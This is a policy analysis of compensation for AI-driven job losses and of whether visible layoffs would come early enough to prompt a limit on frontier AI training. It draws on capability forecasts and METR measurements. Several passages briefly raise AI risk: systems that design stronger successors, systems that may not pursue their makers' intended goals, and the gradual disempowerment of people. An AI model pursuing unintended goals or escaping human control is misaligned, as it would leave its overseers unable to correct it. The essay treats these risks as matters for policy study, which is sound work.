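The Burning Glass Institute's estimate of 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs allows a rough calculation of the cost of compensation. Suppose that each job would have paid $80,000 a year, and that the government replaced half of it:

1,500,000 × $80,000 × 0.5 = $60 billion a year

The salary is an assumption, and AI probably accounts for only part of the gap. The table compares the result with other sums.

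| Sum | Amount | How $60 billion a year compares |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury's starting money for Kelly's fund | $30 billion, once | Twice as much, every year |
| Regular unemployment benefits in recent years of low unemployment | Roughly $30–40 billion a year | One and a half to two times as much |
| OpenAI's revenue in 2025 | About $13 billion | More than four times as much |
| Companies' worldwide investment in AI in 2026, by Goldman Sachs's estimate | More than $1 trillion | Less than 6 per cent |

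Developers' revenues have risen quickly since 2025, so the third comparison already overstates the burden. But Amodei's tax would raise $60 billion only if sales of AI models reached $2 trillion a year, nearly three times Walmart's sales. The industry as a whole could afford the bill now, but only by using money it is investing, and a tax on sales would have to be much higher than 3 per cent to cover it.

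Deciding whom to pay is harder. A graduate whom nobody hired has no previous wage, so a payment set at 75 per cent of that wage would give her nothing, and she usually can't claim unemployment benefits. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, supported Kelly's bill, arguing that its service jobs could help young people in this position.

People who have been laid off are much easier to find and much cheaper to pay than people who were never hired. For someone earning $80,000, Kelly's benefit would come to $30,000 over 26 weeks. Paying that amount to all 208,000 workers in Goldman's count of AI layoffs would have cost about $6.2 billion, part of which ordinary unemployment insurance would have covered. A modest fund could therefore support the workers whose layoffs make the news, who are also the most likely to blame AI, while doing little for the much larger number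 who never got a job.

### Public ownership of AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would take shares instead of cash. The bill justifies this by treating AI as a public resource whose value comes from the books, songs, computer code and conversations of many generations. AI companies with annual sales above $200 million would hand over new voting shares equal to half of the company, and others would do the same when they reached that size. The activist group MoveOn is running a petition for the bill, which had no co-sponsors in late September, three months after Sanders introduced it.

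Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion and would pay out 5 per cent of its average value each year. That is $350 billion, or about $1,030 a year for each of roughly 340 million Americans, and less if some of the money went to health care and housing, as Sanders intends. The headline of *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone $1,000 a month* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, makes this sound like a basic income by describing the yearly payment as monthly. Reason objects that the tax would reduce the value of the shares.

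His model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which has more than $89 billion in assets and paid every Alaskan $1,000 in 2025, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act bill summary*. Alaskans strongly defend their dividend. In 1999, 83 per cent of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on public services.

A similar dividend from AI shares would give voters a reason to oppose a frontier limit. If a limit cut the value of AI companies by 30 per cent, the yearly payment would eventually fall from $1,030 to about $720. The incentive would be stronger than in Alaska because Sanders's fund would at first hold only AI companies. Oil built Alaska's fund, but its money is now spread across investments around the world, so a ban on new drilling would barely change the dividend. Congress could weaken the incentive by having Sanders's fund gradually sell its AI shares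 and buy others, but it would then give up the voting rights that came with the AI shares.

Those votes are the best argument for a safety campaigner to support the fund. With half of the votes at every large AI company, the government could block a training run without passing another law. Whether it would do so depends on who is president, and the Trump administration has wanted faster development. Garekar reported that in June Trump himself was preparing to discuss government stakes with the heads of AI companies.

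Sanders's bill might also slow frontier training by making it harder to raise money. The government's half would stay at half when a company issued new shares, so private owners would bear all of the dilution. If a company sold a tenth of itself to new investors, its private owners would go from 50 per cent to 40 per cent, losing a fifth of their stake instead of the usual tenth. Developers depend on investors to pay for computing power, so this could matter more to them than any job protection now in force.

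The companies have shown some interest in a smaller version. Sam Altman met Sanders in June to discuss a public stake in OpenAI, according to Fortune. The charitable OpenAI Foundation already holds 26 per cent of the company, worth more than $180 billion according to Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*. But the foundation decides how to spend its money and owes the public no dividend. If it paid out 5 per cent of the stake's value each year in equal shares, each American would get about $26 a year.

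### Basic income, guaranteed jobs and a shorter week

A universal basic income gives everyone a regular payment without conditions. Altman has backed the idea for years and helped pay for a trial that gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. At that rate, a national scheme would cost about $4.1 trillion a year. Sanders's fund would have to be worth around $82 trillion to cover that by paying out 5 per cent a year, nearly 12 times his estimate.

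Money may also be the wrong remedy for people who miss work itself. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports a Blue Rose Research survey that asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. Even among young people and non-voters, the groups keenest on being free to follow their own interests, fewer than 30 per cent thought that freedom would be a good thing. Most respondents valued the dignity and purpose of a job and preferred a government job guarantee to a basic income, though consistent Democratic voters leaned towards the basic income.

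Bharat Ramamurti worked on economic policy in the Biden White House and supports Kelly's bill, which would pay for some jobs of this kind. The survey also asked about a hypothetical world. Still, its result fits the March poll, in which respondents preferred new, well-paid jobs to direct payments by three to one. If people want work more than money, direct payments will address only part of their grievance.

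The same respondents chose equal ownership of AI systems by all citizens more often than any other arrangement, and even Trump voters preferred sharing the gains broadly to leaving them in private hands.

A shorter working week would spread the remaining work among more people. Five people working 32 hours do as much as four working 40, so employers could in principle add one job for every four they have now. Sanders introduced a bill for a 32-hour week in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. His staff recommended the change again in a 2025 report on AI and jobs. Under the proposal, workers would keep their full pay, which would raise the cost of an hour's labour by 25 per cent. Where AI can already do the job, employers might buy more AI instead of hiring a fifth person.

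### Whether payment would end the demand for limits

Politicians have limited time and money for AI, and compensation competes with regulation for both. Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI* reads Kelly's earlier plan as a shift from regulation to redistribution. The foundation is a libertarian think tank that dislikes both policies, but other evidence supports its reading. A senior aide told Guggenheim that the three main subjects at House Democrats' July meeting on AI policy were jobs, energy and child safety. Many senior Democrats privately preferred to wait until the next Congress before proposing rules for frontier models. A party could easily fight the 2028 election on a fund for workers and leave those rules until later.

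Compensation would not satisfy everyone who wants AI slowed. Few supporters of a pause in the Just Capital poll wanted it mainly because of job losses, and a payment would not address the others' reasons. But campaigners hoped that job losses would win over people who did not already support a pause, and a payment is most likely to satisfy those people.

Better benefits could also make workers bolder. Someone guaranteed 75 per cent of her pay for six months can refuse a bad job and more easily risk annoying her employer by organising a union. Kelly's bill would give labour experts seats on the council that oversees the fund, and unions could use those seats to press for more. The political scientist Andrea Campbell found that Social Security, the American state pension, similarly turned older people into one of the most active groups in politics. But they mobilised mainly to protect their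 pensions. People paid by an AI fund would probably defend the fund first, and its income would depend on AI companies' profits.

Sterri and Skjelbred's advice that supporters of a ban might have to oppose relief for workers in the short run therefore looks like poor strategy. The trade studies suggest that compensation only partly reduces anger and that late payments can add to it, so blocking a fund would preserve less anger than Sterri and Skjelbred assume. It would also set safety campaigners against the Teamsters and the AFT, which both support Kelly's bill. The AFT is one of the few large unions to endorse a prohibition on superintelligence.

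## Whether visible job losses come before dangerous AI capabilities

A limit on frontier training is of little use to safety campaigners if it takes effect after a company has built the system they fear. The last step of the route is therefore a matter of dates. Let *J* be the date when job losses become visible enough to move voters, *L* the time that legislators and regulators then need to pass a law and start enforcing it, and *D* the date when a company first has the dangerous capability. The route works only if

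*J* + *L* < *D*

Nobody knows any of these three quantities, but forecasters have published dates for two, and past laws give some idea of the third.

The choice of *D* depends on what one considers dangerous. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, watches for the "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on it than employ the best human team without any AI. Such a system need not harm anyone by itself, but the forecasters worry that it would design stronger successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. They think companies are not on track to make sure such a system pursues the goals its makers intended.

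### How long a law takes

In March 2020, Congress passed about $2 trillion of pandemic relief two weeks after President Trump declared a national emergency. But that law handed out money and didn't hurt any powerful industry. Laws that impose duties on companies can take years. The federal law requiring notice of mass layoffs came eleven years after the Youngstown steelworks closed. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the first duties on makers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

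A one-year lag is therefore quick for a rule that a rich industry opposes, and three years is closer to normal. The lag also depends on the law's design. The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would start at once and last until a regulator was ready, whereas an audit system takes effect only after someone licenses the auditors.

Trump opposes limits on frontier AI and can veto bills until January 2029. Unless he changes his mind, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to enact a federal limit before then.

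### When AI might replace the researchers

The newest forecasts rely heavily on one investigation. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. It estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. If the causes combine by multiplying, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times (2^0.8) its earlier level.

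Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used that figure of 1.7 to revise the AI Futures Project's forecasts five days later. They tried several methods:

- They ran their existing model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimates. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027.
- They extended the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. That gave July or September 2027.
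- They extended Anthropic's own chart of how much of its research work AI does, which gave late 2027.
- They extended staff members' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, which gave mid-2028.

All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

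These dates should be treated with some caution. Lifland and colleagues, who want companies to pause, published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a single company, and it discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The forecasts also change a lot. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's date for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months of new evidence. That shift is longer than the shorter of the two legislative lags. As recently as August, the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up this large by November. The model badly underestimated the pace of change, and it could also err in the other direction.

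METR's better-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task (timed on skilled humans) that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated it on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

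METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons grow is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent however the calculation was set up, while errors in measuring how long humans take on the tasks could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 is about four months of growth, which matters little against a three-year lag. However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculated that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

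### When the layoffs might come

Goldman Sachs's outlook for 2027 puts the layoffs later. Cameron quotes its economists as expecting a "slightly softer low-hire, low-fire form of full employment" through 2027, with AI displacement having a larger effect after that. This forecast implies that *J* is January 2028 at the earliest. If *J* is January 2028, a law would bind in January 2029 with a one-year lag or January 2031 with a three-year lag.

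The table works backwards from each capability forecast to the latest date by which job losses would have to be visible. The last row is based on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), which found in February that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029.

| Basis of the forecast | Capability | Date | Losses visible by, with a one-year lag | Losses visible by, with a three-year lag |
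|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's model, matched to METR's estimates | Superhuman AI researcher | February 2027 | February 2026 | February 2024 |
| Anthropic's automation levels, extended | Superhuman AI researcher | Late 2027 | Late 2026 | Late 2024 |
| Staff reports of speed-up, extended | Superhuman AI researcher | Mid-2028 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2025 |
| 65 per cent of the *AI 2027* pace | Superintelligence | Mid-2029 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2026 |

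With a three-year lag, every deadline has already passed. With a one-year lag, only the deadline in the last row falls after Goldman's earliest date, by about six months. Even that margin may be gone, because Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the pace to 75 per cent in July. At that pace, superintelligence would come around the end of 2028 by the same arithmetic.

These forecasts are hard to combine because they assume different futures. If AI able to do all white-collar work arrived in 2027, the calm labour market that Goldman forecasts would probably not last through that year. But the mass layoffs would then come from the same systems that the law was meant to prevent, so *J* would still fall after *D* even if Congress acted immediately.

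Faster progress also means AI capabilities advance further during any given delay. If the pace doubles, companies make as much progress during a three-year legislative lag as they previously made in six years.

### Why layoffs can trail capability

Employers take time to rebuild their work around a new tool. The economic historian Paul David showed that American factories took about four decades after the first power stations to reorganise around electric motors. A similar delay may be happening with AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak* that Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo found "zero financial payoff" from AI outside the big technology companies. Sceptics of the Goldman forecast add that employers keep people on for reasons that have little to do with output.

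The models also do worse at ordinary jobs than their test scores suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six leading models on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for employees. METR itself warns against treating an eight-hour time horizon as the ability to automate a job. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human testers start each task without prior context, like a new hire, and that the tasks are mostly software work with a clear test of success. Most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

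These obstacles slow AI research less, at least in its engineering. Training by reward works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can with code and mathematics, and much of the work of building a model is writing and speeding up code. AI developers can also be the first to use their own models, without having to persuade a cautious insurer or hospital to adopt them.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small pilot in which researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from one of two Anthropic models chosen at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covered only one task, which was very well suited to AI.

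Research that depends on judgment is harder to automate. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the designs useful. A company could hardly fire its researchers while that remained true. But while models were "clearly below the bar" on this work a year ago, newer ones such as Opus 5.5 now rate "borderline above".

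Companies can also keep their strongest models to themselves. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that the acceleration shows up only when unreleased models are counted. Public releases alone suggest a fairly steady trend. An internal model can speed up research for months without replacing any accountants or clerks outside the company. The layoffs that might alarm voters come from models on sale, which are not the most dangerous ones. If a developer holds a model back for six months, legislators who judge by what is on sale are six months further behind than they think.

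Disclosure rules would help them, but job statistics would not. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence METR could not publish, which would not require a new law or depend on layoffs.

### A backlash that does not wait

Voters turned against data centres in 2026 without a wave of layoffs, and workers were already worried about AI. In an October report by the pension company TIAA that Cameron cites, 40 per cent of those surveyed, and 51 per cent of Generation Z, saw AI in the workplace as a threat to their retirement plans.

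In July, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, also called for action on AI's economic effects, according to Guggenheim. They warned of a change larger than the Industrial Revolution in a much shorter time. By the end of October, employers had attributed 121,401 of the year's announced layoffs to AI, about a fifth of the total, and campaigners could use that figure immediately.

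If the lag is counted from the backlash of November 2026, a one-year lag gives a law in November 2027 and a three-year lag gives one in November 2029. The 2027 law would come after the AI Futures Project's earliest dates, at about the same time as the late-2027 forecast, and well before mid-2028. The 2029 law would come after all of these dates, and also after the mid-2029 date for superintelligence.

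But an early backlash helps only if it is about the right issue, and job fears were only a secondary factor in the local votes and the bill to ban superintelligence. Someone who wants a frontier limit by 2028 therefore has more reason to work with existing anger than to wait for the layoffs Goldman forecasts.

### Whether workers lose their leverage first

Waiting for visible job losses is also risky if workers lose influence as AI improves. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued that governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions could gradually stop serving human interests without anyone seizing power. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), comparing AI with oil. Some governments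 that live off oil neglect schools and roads because their income doesn't depend on educated citizens.

On this view, the route can work only while workers are angry enough to act and employers still need them. A strike by staff whom a model could soon replace would mostly save the employer their wages, and might speed up their replacement.

The main weakness of the argument is that people without economic leverage can still vote. Pensioners cannot strike, yet American politicians are reluctant to cut Social Security. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971 and ended conscription in 1973, and young men kept the vote. The oil comparison also provides evidence for both sides. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy, but Norway was a settled democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one. People seem more likely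 to keep rights they held before a windfall than to win new ones afterwards.

None of these cases is a full test, because workers still funded the state in each one. Income and payroll taxes on individuals supply more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, and most of that comes from pay. A government funded by taxes on a handful of AI companies would have more reason to hesitate before limiting them, however its citizens voted. That is a problem for the 2030s or later. Before then, displaced workers will still be able to vote, though they will have lost the power to strike.

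Voting is slower than striking, however, because a union can strike as soon as its contract expires, while voters must wait until November 2028 to choose a president, who takes office the following January. Unions also use members' dues to turn votes into bills, and they lose that money when members lose their jobs. The workers who are hardest to replace, such as the electricians who wire data centres, keep their bargaining power but may want to use it differently from those who lose their jobs.

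### If progress is slower

Some well-informed people expect much slower progress, in which case the order could reverse. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts that extend METR's measure of task length with figures that OpenAI and Google published on the tasks their own staff give to AI. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the forecast tasks were 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than those in Google's.

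A ratio of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, real work would trail the forecasts by only 18 months. Naam's stronger evidence is that from June to October, the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied, so the gap was widening. But four months is a short period for judging a trend, and this evidence doesn't contradict METR's finding that Anthropic's overall progress has sped up.

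The economist Daron Acemoglu told Guggenheim that recent progress in AI had surprised him, but that he still thought it unrealistic to expect AI to do 40 or 50 per cent of entry-level jobs within a couple of years. He does expect it to be able to do 10 per cent of jobs within ten years. If losses on that scale became obvious in 2029 and a law to slow AI development took effect three years later, the law would be in force four years before a dangerous capability that arrived in 2036.

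Slow job losses are harder to see, though. Losing 10 per cent of jobs over ten years means losing 1 per cent a year, about as many people as American employers lay off in an ordinary month. Acemoglu is right that the disruption would be huge, but much of it would come from employers hiring fewer people.

People who expect slow progress also have less reason to want a frontier limit. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to spread through the economy. That would leave plenty of time to pass a limit, but they argued that governments should make society more resilient instead of restricting development.

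The timing works best between these forecasts, and a recession could bring that about, since employers tend to delay automation layoffs until downturns. Lichtenberg reported that Goldman's economists project AI could displace one worker in 11. If a recession came in 2028, many of those cuts might fall just before a presidential election, and a new president and Congress could pass a limit on AI development in 2029. That would require voters who lost their jobs in the recession to blame AI, and the limit would come in time only if AI development still needed human researchers.
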